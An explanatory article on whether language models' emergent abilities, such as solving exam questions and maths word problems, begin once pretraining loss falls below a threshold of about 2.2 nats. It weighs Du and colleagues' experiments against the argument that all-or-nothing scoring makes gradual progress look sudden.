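# Pretraining loss thresholds and emergent abilities in language models

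## What is an emergent ability, and what does pretraining loss measure?

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Developers pretrain it on a very large body of text, repeatedly adjusting it to give more probability to the piece that actually comes next. Pretraining does not specifically teach arithmetic or law, yet large pretrained models can add numbers and pass law exams. On some tasks, models do no better than guessing until they reach a certain size, and then scores start to climb. Researchers call such skills emergent abilities. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) proposed that scores start to climb when pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, falls below a certain level.

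Tokens are pieces of text, either whole words or fragments of words. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a model's size is its number of parameters. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved part-way through training. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, commonly approximated as 6 × parameters × training tokens. The 6 arises because, for each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations (one multiplication and one addition) when the model makes its prediction, and working out the adjustment afterwards takes about four more. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations.

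### The original definition

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Du and colleagues later set out to revise this definition.

One of their examples is arithmetic. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models score close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute. Scores begin to rise with the 13-billion-parameter version, which took about 2 × 10²² operations to train. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, reports that the full-size model got 80.2% right on a separate set of three-digit additions.

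The definition has two parts. The first is an observation that small models lack the ability and large models have it. The second is a claim that extrapolating from the small models' scores would not have predicted the ability. Wei and colleagues treat the second as a consequence of the first. This is true in a narrow sense, because extrapolating from scores that stay flat at zero predicts a score of zero for larger models. But it rules out only forecasts based on those scores. Someone who tracked a different quantity that kept changing while the scores stayed flat might predict the ability, even though the small models lack it.

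Researchers have misread a flat performance curve at least once. GPT-3 stayed at chance on Word in Context, a test of word meaning, when given one worked example. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause, and suggested training a different kind of model at a comparable size. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance on the same test without that change.

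Whether an ability looks emergent depends partly on which models exist. In Wei and colleagues' table of models, the GPT-3 family has nothing between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher family has nothing between 7.1 billion and 280 billion. With gaps that wide, a gradual rise in performance and a sudden one can look alike. Someone also has to decide when an ability counts as absent. Two of the co-authors sorted 210 tasks by hand into emergent and not emergent, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that "near-random" is partly a matter of judgement.

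"Absent" here means at chance level, the score a model would get by guessing without using the question. Multiple-choice tests are usually scored by accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, and chance is one divided by the number of options. MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, offers four options per question, so chance is 25%. The smallest PaLM model, with 8 billion parameters, scores 25.4%. When the model has to write out an answer, as on the maths word problems in GSM8K, researchers often use exact match, which gives credit only if the answer is identical to the reference answer. Chance is then practically zero. Neither measure gives partial credit on a question, and some researchers suspect that this produces the apparent jumps.

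### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss is the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the token that actually comes next. For a text of n tokens, x₁ to xₙ, it is

L = −(1/n) × [ln p(x₁) + ln p(x₂ | x₁) + … + ln p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

where each p is the probability the model gave to that token on the basis of the tokens before it. The technical name is cross-entropy. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, the convention in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020).

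Suppose the next three tokens of a text are "boiled the kettle", and the model gave them probabilities of 0.02, 0.5 and 0.1. The negative logarithms are 3.91, 0.69 and 2.30. The loss is their average, about 2.30 nats per token. A model that gave each token a probability of 0.1 would have exactly the same loss. A token with probability 1 would contribute zero, and the contribution grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

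Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is easier to picture. In the example, the perplexity is 10, so on average the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens. The most important loss value in Du and colleagues' work is 2.2 nats per token, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 9.0. Dividing the loss by ln 2 (0.693) converts it to about 3.2 bits per token. A drop in loss from 2.3 to 2.2, though barely visible on a chart, is therefore equivalent to going from ten equally likely tokens to nine, on average.

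Loss cannot fall to zero, because text is not fully predictable. Sometimes either "kettle" or "water" could come next, and even a perfect predictor could not determine which. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) defines the minimum loss as the conditional entropy, which is the uncertainty that remains about the next token once the preceding text is known.

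Pretraining loss is also an average over very different kinds of text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, measured their 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on each kind separately, using bits per byte, which divides the loss by the length of the text in bytes instead of tokens. Chinchilla scored 0.337 on code from GitHub and 1.111 on a set of mathematics problems. A single loss figure averages over differences this large, which matters when inferring abilities from it. The probability that a model gives to the right answer to an exam question is e to the power of minus its loss on that answer given the question. But, as Du and colleagues point out, this loss is not the pretraining loss, and the two do not have to move together mathematically, so whether they do must be tested empirically.

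Loss per token also depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so a loss of 2.2 nats per token may not mean the same thing for two model families. Bits per byte corrects for differences in tokenization, but not for differences in the text.

### Why models of different sizes can have the same loss

Unlike scores on arithmetic tests, loss falls smoothly as models grow. Researchers summarise the fall in a scaling law, a fitted formula. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted their final losses with

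L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. In words, the loss is the sum of a floor, a penalty for being small and a penalty for having trained on too little text. The floor E should correspond to the unpredictability of the text itself. The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third as training goes on. Their fitted values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

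Since the two penalties add, a model can make up for a large one with a small other. Here are three ways to arrive at a loss of 2.10 with these constants (the arithmetic is only an illustration, and no one trained these particular models):

| Parameters | Training tokens | Penalty for size | Penalty for data | Loss | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 1.3 trillion | 0.24 | 0.17 | 2.10 | 2.3 × 10²² |
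| 10 billion | 310 billion | 0.16 | 0.25 | 2.10 | 1.9 × 10²² |
| 70 billion | 120 billion | 0.08 | 0.33 | 2.10 | 5.0 × 10²² |

The largest model is more than twenty times the size of the smallest but predicts text no better. However, a model with fewer than about 650 million parameters could not reach a loss of 2.10 with any amount of training text, because its size alone adds more than 0.41 to the loss.

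These figures may be less accurate outside the range of the fit. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested how well the formula predicts the losses of larger training runs from smaller ones, and the errors grew as the gap in compute widened. The trade-off between model size and data does not depend on the exact constants.

The same formula shows that compute does not determine the loss either. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with about as much compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. The formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. On MMLU, Gopher scores 60.0% and Chinchilla 67.5%.

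### Why size came to look like the wrong measure

A year later, *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues at Meta, 2023) provided the strongest evidence against using model size to predict ability. LLaMA-13B, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens, scored 46.9% on MMLU, against 43.9% for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. By the 6 × N × D rule, its training took about 7.8 × 10²² operations, a quarter as many as GPT-3's training.

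A small model trained on enough text can have an ability that the 2022 definition describes as "present in larger models". Wei and colleagues list 175 billion parameters as the size at which the GPT-3 family first scores above chance on MMLU. The next model down in that family has 13 billion parameters and does not beat chance, but LLaMA-13B, which is the same size, scores higher than the full GPT-3. Training compute is not a much better predictor. LLaMA's 7-billion-parameter version scores 35.1%, while the 8-billion-parameter PaLM, trained with nearly the same compute, scores at chance.

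Loss partly explains how LLaMA-13B could match GPT-3, a model thirteen times its size. The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues gives the two models nearly equal losses, 2.02 for LLaMA-13B and 2.00 for GPT-3. This doesn't explain LLaMA-13B's three-point lead, and the figures are a rough guide at best because the models were trained on different text. Du and colleagues credit LLaMA's better data filtering as well as its extra training tokens.

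Parameter count alone has also become a poor guide to how much a model has learned, because some developers now train small models on much more data per parameter to save on running costs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives about 20 training tokens per parameter as the ratio that minimises loss for a fixed training budget. GPT-3 had fewer than 2. LLaMA-13B had 77, because Touvron and colleagues were willing to spend more on training to get a small model that was cheaper to run. Meta went further with the smaller models in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which it trained far past the compute-optimal point.

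A simpler objection to using model size is that it stays the same throughout training while the model's abilities change, so it cannot show when an ability appears. Loss can be measured at every checkpoint, so it can mark that moment. Touvron and colleagues tracked their models' scores on several question-answering and common-sense tests during training. On most of the tests, scores rose steadily as perplexity fell. The two exceptions were a test with erratic scores and one whose scores tracked perplexity less closely.

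In 2022, Wei and colleagues plotted the MMLU scores of Gopher and Chinchilla models against perplexity on a set of Wikipedia text, as well as against model size and compute. The curves looked similar because perplexity and compute were correlated in those models. The researchers warned that this correlation might not last, and suggested viewing emergence as a function of many correlated variables.

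Du and colleagues claim that, on certain tasks, a model stays at chance level until its pretraining loss falls below a particular value, then improves as the loss falls further, regardless of its size or how many tokens it trained on. In their own models, which all use the same training text, tokenizer and architecture, that value is about 2.2 nats per token for both exam questions and maths word problems.

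## What did the experiments behind the loss-threshold claim find?

The figure of 2.2 comes from three large training runs. Du and colleagues, of Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, trained models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters. They trained the two smaller models on 3 trillion tokens each and the largest on 2.5 trillion. They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens, or roughly 70 for each of the smaller models and 58 for the largest. They tested the checkpoints on twelve tasks and plotted each score against the checkpoint's pretraining loss.

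They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 billion to 500 billion tokens each. They did this so that each model would complete its own learning-rate schedule. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it over a run so that it reaches its minimum at the last token, and the small final steps reduce the loss further. A checkpoint from the middle of a long run has not had those steps, so it differs from the model that a shorter, completed run would produce.

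All 31 models had nearly the same architecture as LLaMA. They shared a training corpus with four English tokens for every Chinese one, and web pages made up about 80% of the English part. The plots show training loss, measured on the text the model is learning from at the time. This loss would be misleadingly low on text the model had already trained on, but 93.4% of the documents appear only once in training, so it should be close to the loss on new text.

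The twelve tasks are six kinds of test, each in English and in Chinese. The table gives two correlations between score and loss, which the researchers calculated from the pooled checkpoints of the three large models. Spearman's correlation depends only on the rank order of the values, and equals −1 if every fall in loss comes with a rise in score. Pearson's equals −1 only if the points lie on a straight line.

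| Task | What it tests | Spearman | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | General knowledge, English | −0.996 | −0.994 |
| NLPCC-KBQA | General knowledge, Chinese | −0.984 | −0.982 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing what happens next, English | −0.996 | −0.994 |
| ClozeT | Choosing what happens next, Chinese | −0.986 | −0.985 |
| RACE | Reading comprehension, English | −0.977 | −0.963 |
| C3 | Reading comprehension, Chinese | −0.988 | −0.993 |
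| WinoGrande | What a pronoun refers to, English | −0.978 | −0.988 |
| CLUEWSC | What a pronoun refers to, Chinese | −0.947 | −0.972 |
| MMLU | Exam questions, English | −0.804 | −0.903 |
| C-Eval | Exam questions, Chinese | −0.831 | −0.884 |
| GSM8K | Maths word problems, English | −0.975 | −0.874 |
| GSM8K-Chinese | Maths word problems, Chinese | −0.948 | −0.829 |

### Models of different sizes follow the same curve

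When scores were plotted against loss, the points from the three large models lay along a single curve for each task. On TriviaQA, for example, the points from two of the models were indistinguishable at a loss of about 2.00. The 28 smaller models showed a similar pattern, with more scatter when the researchers included checkpoints from the middle of each run. A small model trained for a long time and a large model trained briefly got about the same scores if they had the same loss.

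Du and colleagues cite the Pearson correlations as evidence that models of different sizes follow the same curve. But the correlations pool all the checkpoints, so they can be strong even when the curves differ. Suppose two models improved in a straight line over a 50-point range as loss fell, with one always five points ahead of the other at the same loss. The pooled correlation would still be about −0.985, stronger than the figure for RACE. A direct test would be to check whether a model's size helps predict its score once its loss is known. The researchers did not report one, so the case for a shared curve rests mainly on the plots.

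A single loss, averaged over both languages, predicted English and Chinese scores about equally well. The researchers infer that models learn the two languages in a similar way. That may be true, but every model was trained on the same four-to-one mixture of the two languages, so the experiment did not test whether the overall loss would still predict Chinese scores if the share of Chinese text changed.

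When the researchers plotted the scores against training compute instead of loss, the three models fell on different curves for most tasks. By the end of training, the 1.5B model had 2,000 training tokens per parameter, the 6B model 500 and the 32B model 78. A small model trained that far past the efficient ratio gains little from extra compute, so it can have a higher loss than a larger model trained with the same compute. If the researchers had kept all three models at the efficient ratio, loss would have fallen in step with compute, and the plots could not have shown which was the better predictor.

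The researchers also checked models from other developers. For LLaMA, they read losses and scores off the graphs that Touvron and colleagues had published, which cover six question-answering and common-sense tasks. Most points from the four LLaMA sizes followed one curve per task. The exception was LLaMA-65B, which scored worse than smaller models with the same loss for about the first 10% of its training tokens, while its loss was above 1.8.

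Du and colleagues suggest that the published graphs may have been smoothed by averaging each point with earlier ones, which distorts the start of a curve most. This explanation works only if smoothing affected the scores more than the loss. Smoothing makes a rising score appear lower than it is, so the model looks worse than it is. It also makes a falling loss appear higher than it is, so the model's scores look too good for that loss. The researchers could not investigate further without LLaMA's intermediate checkpoints. For now, the published results show LLaMA-65B scoring differently from other models with the same loss.

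The other check used Pythia, a family of open models released with their intermediate checkpoints. The researchers measured the loss of four Pythia models, from 1.4 to 12 billion parameters, on the Pile, a public text collection. All four models followed the same curve of performance against loss on each of the six tasks tested, which included answering science questions and predicting the last word of a passage.

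### Four tasks start late

On eight of the twelve tasks, scores improve from the first checkpoint onwards. On MMLU, C-Eval, GSM8K and GSM8K-Chinese, all three large models stay at chance level until the loss falls to about 2.2, then improve gradually. Du and colleagues also scored MMLU and C-Eval with continuous metrics and reported the same turning point.

RACE and MMLU both consist of multiple-choice exam questions, and the researchers included solved examples in the prompts for both. RACE scores improve from the start, so the need to learn the format probably doesn't fully explain why MMLU scores start improving later. The researchers suspect that the reason is MMLU's greater difficulty. RACE asks about a passage in the prompt, while MMLU draws on knowledge from school, university and professional exams.

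"From the start" here means from the first checkpoint, when a model has already trained on about 43 billion tokens. The tokenizer has a vocabulary of about 65,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a loss of ln 65,000, or about 11.1 nats. The plots begin below 3. A model with a loss of 11.1 cannot answer trivia questions, so TriviaQA scores must also have risen above chance somewhere between 11.1 and 3, before the first measurement. MMLU differs in that its scores rise above chance after the first checkpoint, so the plots show the rise.

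The researchers tested the same three large models on three more tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tests. The tasks were unscrambling words, arithmetic, and transliteration involving the International Phonetic Alphabet, all of which Wei and colleagues had classed as emergent. The researchers left out a fourth task, detecting figures of speech, because it had too few questions to give stable scores. They report a clear tipping point on each of the three tasks but do not give the loss at which it occurs.

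### The definition

On the basis of these results, Du and colleagues redefine an ability as emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower pretraining loss have it. They write performance on such a task as

performance = f(L) if L < η

performance = 0 if L ≥ η

where L is the pretraining loss, η is the loss threshold, and f is a function that rises as the loss falls. They rescale the scores so that chance level is 0, which on MMLU means 25% accuracy. Combining this formula with a scaling law gives a corresponding threshold in model size.

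The formula is stricter than the definition. An ability meets the definition if it is absent at some higher loss and present at some lower one, so performance on TriviaQA counts as emergent too. The formula adds that performance is exactly flat above a particular loss and improves below it, and that this loss is the same for models of every size. These added claims are the ones that need experimental support.

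The formula allows performance to change in two ways at the threshold η. If f starts from zero there, the curve has a kink, where its slope changes but its value does not jump. If f starts above zero, performance jumps. The researchers describe a gradual climb, which matches the first case. The formula also allows η to differ between tasks.

### How strong is the evidence for 2.2?

Of the 31 models, only the three large ones can show an ability appearing at a loss of 2.2. The 28 smaller models, with plotted losses from about 2.6 to about 2.2, stayed close to chance on all four late-starting tasks. These results support the claim that models with losses above the threshold perform at chance, whatever their size. But a compute threshold would produce the same result, because none of the 28 took more than about 9 × 10²¹ operations to train, whereas the 32B model took about 4.8 × 10²³.

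Du and colleagues acknowledge that LLaMA and Pythia cannot be used to test the threshold on MMLU or GSM8K. Touvron and colleagues did not publish curves for either benchmark during training, and the largest Pythia model does not beat chance on either. Pythia's losses on the Pile run from about 1.9 to 1.6, well below the 2.2 threshold. Losses on different text with a different tokenizer are not comparable, so these figures do not contradict the claim, but 2.2 has no significance outside this one set of models.

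The agreement between the three runs is still some evidence for a loss threshold. A larger model needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss, so the three models must have reached a loss of 2.2 after different numbers of tokens. An event at a fixed token count, such as a batch of unusually useful documents, could not easily produce the same threshold in all three.

However, the researchers trained each of these models only once. They give no error bars because, they say, repeating the runs would take too much compute. The 32B run alone used 2,048 A100 processors for 20 days. A model starts training from random parameter values, and *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) cites earlier work as having established that emergence varies randomly with those values. A second 6B run might therefore have begun to score above chance at a different loss. If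 this variation were very large, the three runs would probably not have agreed as well as they did, but three runs are too few to measure it.

The researchers also read the value 2.2 off the plots. They report no fitted change point, which would be the value of η that best matches the scores for a given task and model, and they give no interval around 2.2. They had nearly 200 checkpoints to fit, and fitting would also have let them compare the threshold formula with a smooth curve that has no threshold.

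The threshold is harder to read from such a plot for C-Eval than for MMLU, because the version of C-Eval used here has only 1,346 questions and MMLU has ten times as many. Guessing on C-Eval gives 25% on average with a standard error of 1.2 points, so a single checkpoint has to score about 27.4% to stand out from guessing. Suppose, for illustration, that accuracy rises from 25% at a loss of 2.2 to 60% at a loss of 1.75. If it rises in a straight line, it passes 27.4% at a loss of 2.17. If it rises with the square of the distance from the threshold, it passes 27.4% only at 2.08, and the visible start of improvement comes more than 0.1 nats after the real one.

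#### What the correlations imply

The Pearson correlations are weaker on the four late-starting tasks. Du and colleagues argue that this confirms that these abilities are emergent, but a smooth curve with no threshold can also have a weak Pearson correlation. For example, suppose a score rises from 0.4% to 40% as the loss falls, growing by the same factor with each equal fall in loss. If the losses are evenly spaced, the Pearson correlation is −0.874, the same as for GSM8K.

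Spearman's correlation is more useful here. On a truly flat stretch, scores differ only by chance, so their order should be unrelated to the order of the losses, which should weaken the correlation. Yet GSM8K's correlation is −0.975, almost the same as the −0.977 for RACE, which has no flat stretch.

GSM8K could still have a flat stretch, but this limits how long it can be. If a share p of the checkpoints lies on a flat stretch in random order, and all the others are in perfect order, the expected correlation is approximately −(1 − p³). Because p is cubed, a short flat stretch has little effect, and the correlation is still −0.992 when p is 20%. GSM8K's correlation corresponds to a flat stretch of 29% of the checkpoints, and MMLU's correlation of −0.804 to one of 58%. If GSM8K scores on the flat stretch are all exactly zero, they are tied, and the expected correlation is −√(1 − p³). That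 raises GSM8K's share to 37%, which is still well below MMLU's.

Both tasks use the same checkpoints, so if both had a flat stretch ending at 2.2, the same share of checkpoints would lie on it. The correlations could differ for several reasons. MMLU scores may also be somewhat disordered below the threshold, which would weaken the correlation without a longer flat stretch. GSM8K scores may already be rising slightly above 2.2, by amounts too small to see on an axis that goes up to 40%, or the two tasks may have different thresholds. The correlations alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but they are a reason to doubt that GSM8K performance is flat all the way down to 2.2.

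Other researchers would need the individual scores or the checkpoints to settle the matter. Du and colleagues say they cannot release the training corpus because it contains proprietary material, and they suggest using open collections such as RedPajama instead. They promise to release checkpoints of the smaller models, but those models stayed close to chance on the four tasks.

#### Limits the researchers state

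In the published abstract, Du and colleagues restrict the claim to Transformers, the standard architecture for language models, with a fixed corpus, tokenizer and architecture. An earlier version of the abstract did not include this restriction. They did not test architectures that send each token through only part of the network, or models that are not Transformers. Their models and LLaMA all used AdamW as the optimizer, the procedure that turns errors into parameter adjustments. A different optimizer might lead to different abilities at the same loss.

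They also warn against treating the result as a reason to build ever larger models, since nothing guarantees that further thresholds exist at lower losses. Instruction tuning, which trains a pretrained model further on examples of instructions and good responses, can raise MMLU scores without further pretraining.

### Why would four tasks share one threshold?

Du and colleagues call it surprising that four tasks with different subjects, languages and answer formats all start to improve at a pretraining loss of around 2.2. Their formula doesn't imply that different tasks should share a threshold.

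The four tasks are less independent than they seem, because GSM8K-Chinese is a machine translation of GSM8K corrected by people, and C-Eval is a Chinese counterpart of MMLU. It would be more surprising if a model trained on both languages learned to solve word problems much earlier in one than in the other. The main result that needs explaining is that performance on exam questions and maths problems starts to improve at the same loss.

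The agreement between the thresholds could be a coincidence. The plots of the three large models cover a loss range of about 1 nat. If two thresholds were equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, they would be within 0.1 nats of each other 19% of the time. Thresholds at 2.15 and 2.25 would probably both look like "about 2.2" on these plots, so the agreement is only weak evidence for a common cause.

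A common cause would have to be something that helps with both exam questions and maths problems but that the other eight tasks do not need. Learning to choose among lettered options does not fit, because RACE also needs it and GSM8K does not. The researchers suggest difficulty, which can explain why the four tasks start improving later than the others. It doesn't explain why they start together, unless exam questions and maths problems happen to be equally difficult for a language model.

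A small-scale experiment found different thresholds for different abilities. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) tested models of several sizes on an artificial recall problem that required retrieving information from earlier in the input. Larger models acquired the abilities after fewer training examples, but models of different sizes mostly acquired a given ability at about the same loss. That loss was about 0.065 for the prediction one step after the final cue and slightly above 0.1 for the prediction two steps after it. These values are on the problem's own scale and are not comparable with the loss of 2.2. In one set of results, the smallest model acquired the one-step ability at a loss about 0.02 higher than the others.

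This supports the idea that loss is a better predictor than model size of when an ability appears, at least on a toy problem. It gives no reason to expect unrelated abilities to appear at the same loss. Du and colleagues' three BIG-bench tasks could further test whether they do, because word unscrambling and phonetic transliteration have little in common with exam questions, and the scores are already plotted against loss.

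## Is the threshold produced by the way answers are scored?

Accuracy and exact match give full marks or none, so a model whose answers are gradually improving scores nothing on a question until it gets the answer right. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that this can make steady progress look like a sudden new ability. If they are right about the four late-starting tasks, progress could begin at a higher loss and only become visible in the scores at 2.2.

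### How steady progress can look sudden

Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long and a model gets credit only if every token is right. If errors are independent, the chance of a fully correct answer is the per-token accuracy raised to the 20th power.

| Per-token accuracy | Average number of wrong tokens | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |

When per-token accuracy is below 0.80, a model gets almost no answers right. A model that improved from 0.50 to 0.70 would still get fewer than one answer in a thousand right, but counting wrong tokens would show the improvement.

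Schaeffer and colleagues base their argument on this arithmetic. They assume that loss per token falls smoothly as models grow, so the probability of getting each token right rises smoothly, but a score that requires many correct tokens in a row rises sharply. They acknowledge that errors in neighbouring tokens are not independent. The rise can also look sharper if the test has too few questions to detect very low success rates, or if too few large models are tested to fill in the steep part of the curve.

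"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether scoring produces the threshold, using GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. For answers of four or five digits, accuracy stayed near zero and then rose sharply as the models grew. When the same outputs were rescored by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or replaced to correct the answer, the improvement was gradual. With more test questions, even the smallest model's accuracy was above chance. But the paper lists only four model sizes as available, and four points can't reliably distinguish a smooth curve from one with a kink.

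The researchers also looked at a wider sample, BIG-bench, where more than 92% of the hand-labelled cases of emergence involved either exact match or multiple-choice accuracy. That figure depends partly on how often BIG-bench uses those two metrics. But the researchers respond that BIG-bench often scores a task in several ways, and that emergence rarely shows up under the other metrics.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also deliberately produces apparent emergence in small networks trained to compress and reconstruct images. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the networks were scored by counting the images with an error below a chosen cut-off, they seemed to gain the ability abruptly.

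This shows that scoring can create an apparent threshold, not that it always does. The paper explicitly leaves open the possibility that language models can have emergent abilities. Schaeffer was less careful in an article by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI: "The mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric."

#### The maths problems are open to this objection

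The argument fits GSM8K well. A model has to write out several steps, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the final number. In the 20-token example, accuracy equals e to the power of −20 times the loss per token on the answer. If that loss falls linearly with pretraining loss, accuracy grows exponentially, and the per-token probability only has to rise from 0.76 to 0.96 for accuracy to rise from 0.4% to 40%. The curve would look flat at first even though it has no threshold.

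The test is also too small to register the early part of such a curve. The version of GSM8K that Du and colleagues used has 1,319 questions, so a model with a true success rate of 0.1% has a 27% chance of getting none right.

Du and colleagues retested MMLU and C-Eval with continuous metrics, but not GSM8K or its Chinese translation, so Schaeffer and colleagues' objection remains unanswered for half of the late-starting tasks. A continuous metric is harder to choose for these word problems. The probability a model assigns to the reference solution is an obvious candidate, but a word problem usually has many valid solutions, and the model may assign a higher probability to a different one.

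### Counting very rare successes

In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) kept the all-or-nothing score but measured it more finely. They objected that a smoother metric does not explain why the score people care about suddenly rises. Someone who needs a working program, for example, cares how often the whole program will work.

Their method, PassUntil, has a model answer the same question repeatedly, choosing tokens with some randomness, until it succeeds once or twice. The estimated success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts, so two successes in 40,000 attempts gives 0.005%. The researchers usually allow up to 100,000 attempts, which lets them detect rates that an ordinary test would record as zero.

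They trained two series of models, from 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, with about 20 training tokens per parameter. They tested them on writing short programs (HumanEval), naming a film from a string of emoji, and working out dates. The small models did succeed occasionally, and success rates rose steadily with size. The rates approximately followed

success rate = exp(−c × N^−α)

where N is the number of parameters, and c and α are constants fitted to each task. The formula comes from the same reasoning as the 20-token example: if the loss on every token of the answer falls as a power of model size, so does their sum. For HumanEval in the first series, the fitted curve rises from roughly 0.01% for the smallest model to about 6% for the largest, with no flat stretch. Wider studies had treated the emoji task as a standard example of emergence.

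Hu and colleagues then forecast the 2.4-billion-parameter model's results from those of models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. They fitted either one curve to the whole test or a separate curve to each question. For questions too hard to yield enough successes, they estimated the success rate from the model's loss on the reference answer.

| Test and model series | Actual success rate | Forecast from one curve | Forecast from separate curves | Error with separate curves |
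|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, series 1 | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% | 0.05% |
| HumanEval, series 2 | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% | 2.9% |
| Dates, series 2 | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% | 1.7% |
| Emoji films, series 2 | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% | 19% |

The errors are relative to the actual rate, and the 0.05% given in the abstract is the smallest of the four. The forecasts extend only from 1.5 to 2.4 billion parameters, a factor of 1.6, and the largest model still fails at least 94% of the time. They are better evidence that low scores contain usable information than that anyone could forecast a much larger model's performance.

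On five of eight BIG-bench tasks with deliberately unnatural patterns, such as dates in an odd format, success rates accelerated faster than the formula allows. On the other three, the smallest models sometimes had no successes in 100,000 attempts. Each test had only 20 questions. Hu and colleagues prove that if a task requires several correct steps in a row and each step follows the formula, improvement on the whole task would slow relative to the formula, so the need for several steps can't explain the acceleration. They suggest that larger models contain a second, better method for the task, but they tested this only loosely.

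PassUntil could settle whether GSM8K has a threshold. If success rates rise steadily from 0.001% while the loss is still above 2.2, the flat stretch comes from the size of the test. If they stay level and then rise at 2.2, the threshold is real. However, many GSM8K answers are small whole numbers, which a model can guess by luck. Lucky guesses hardly matter when scores are above 1%, but they could outnumber real solutions at a success rate of 0.001%. Hu and colleagues had the same problem with films whose titles are common words, and removed those films.

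### Do continuous metrics remove the threshold on exam questions?

The 20-token argument does not apply to MMLU and C-Eval, because each answer is a single letter. Right-or-wrong scoring can still hide progress on these tests. If a model raises the probability of the correct option from 10% to 30%, it still gets no credit when it gives another option a probability of 50%.

Du and colleagues therefore scored these tests with two continuous measures, the average probability of the correct option and the Brier score. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the ideal ones, which are 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest, so lower is better. The probability of the correct option started to rise near the same loss as accuracy did. The Brier score, however, was already improving before the loss fell to the threshold, and it continued to improve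 below it.

The researchers discount that earlier improvement. They imagine a model that always answers A with complete confidence. Its Brier score is 0 for the quarter of questions where A is right and 2 for the rest, which averages 1.5. A model that gives every option 25% also ignores the question, but it scores half that, 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. Du and colleagues conclude that 0.75 is the level of guessing and that decreases in the score above that level are not real improvement on the task.

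A real model can behave much like the always-A model. *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance* (2024) tested models on versions of MMLU in which one letter is never correct. In one test format, GPT-2 scored almost zero when the unused letter was A and 33% when it was any other letter, as a model that always picks A would.

But the conclusion that nothing above 0.75 counts is too strong. A model might give A 71% and each other letter just under 10%, whatever the question. If it then learns a little, it might give the correct letter 1.65 times as much weight on every question, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1.

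| Model | Accuracy | Average probability of correct option | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers A | 25% | 25% | 1.50 |
| Gives every option 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.75 |
| Leans towards A, knows nothing | 25% | 25% | 1.03 |
| Leans towards A, knows a little | 25% | 31% | 0.90 |

The last model has learned something about every question, but its accuracy hasn't changed, because it still gives A the highest probability each time. Its Brier score is also worse than that of uniform guessing. Under Du and colleagues' rule, its progress would not be counted.

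The average probability of the correct option does detect it. When each letter is correct equally often, as Du and colleagues found on both tests, any model whose answers don't depend on the question averages exactly 25%, however strongly it favors one letter. On their plots this measure stays near 25% until the loss reaches about 2.2, so the earlier fall in the Brier score probably comes from a weakening bias toward particular letters. This supports their position better than the 0.75 cut-off does, and it is the best evidence that the MMLU threshold is not merely a product of right-or-wrong scoring.

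#### Could the Brier score still give an early warning?

If models always lost their preference for one letter shortly before they learned to answer, a falling Brier score would predict the ability. It still wouldn't measure the ability itself, because the score would fall in the same way for a model that settled at 25% per option and never learned anything more.

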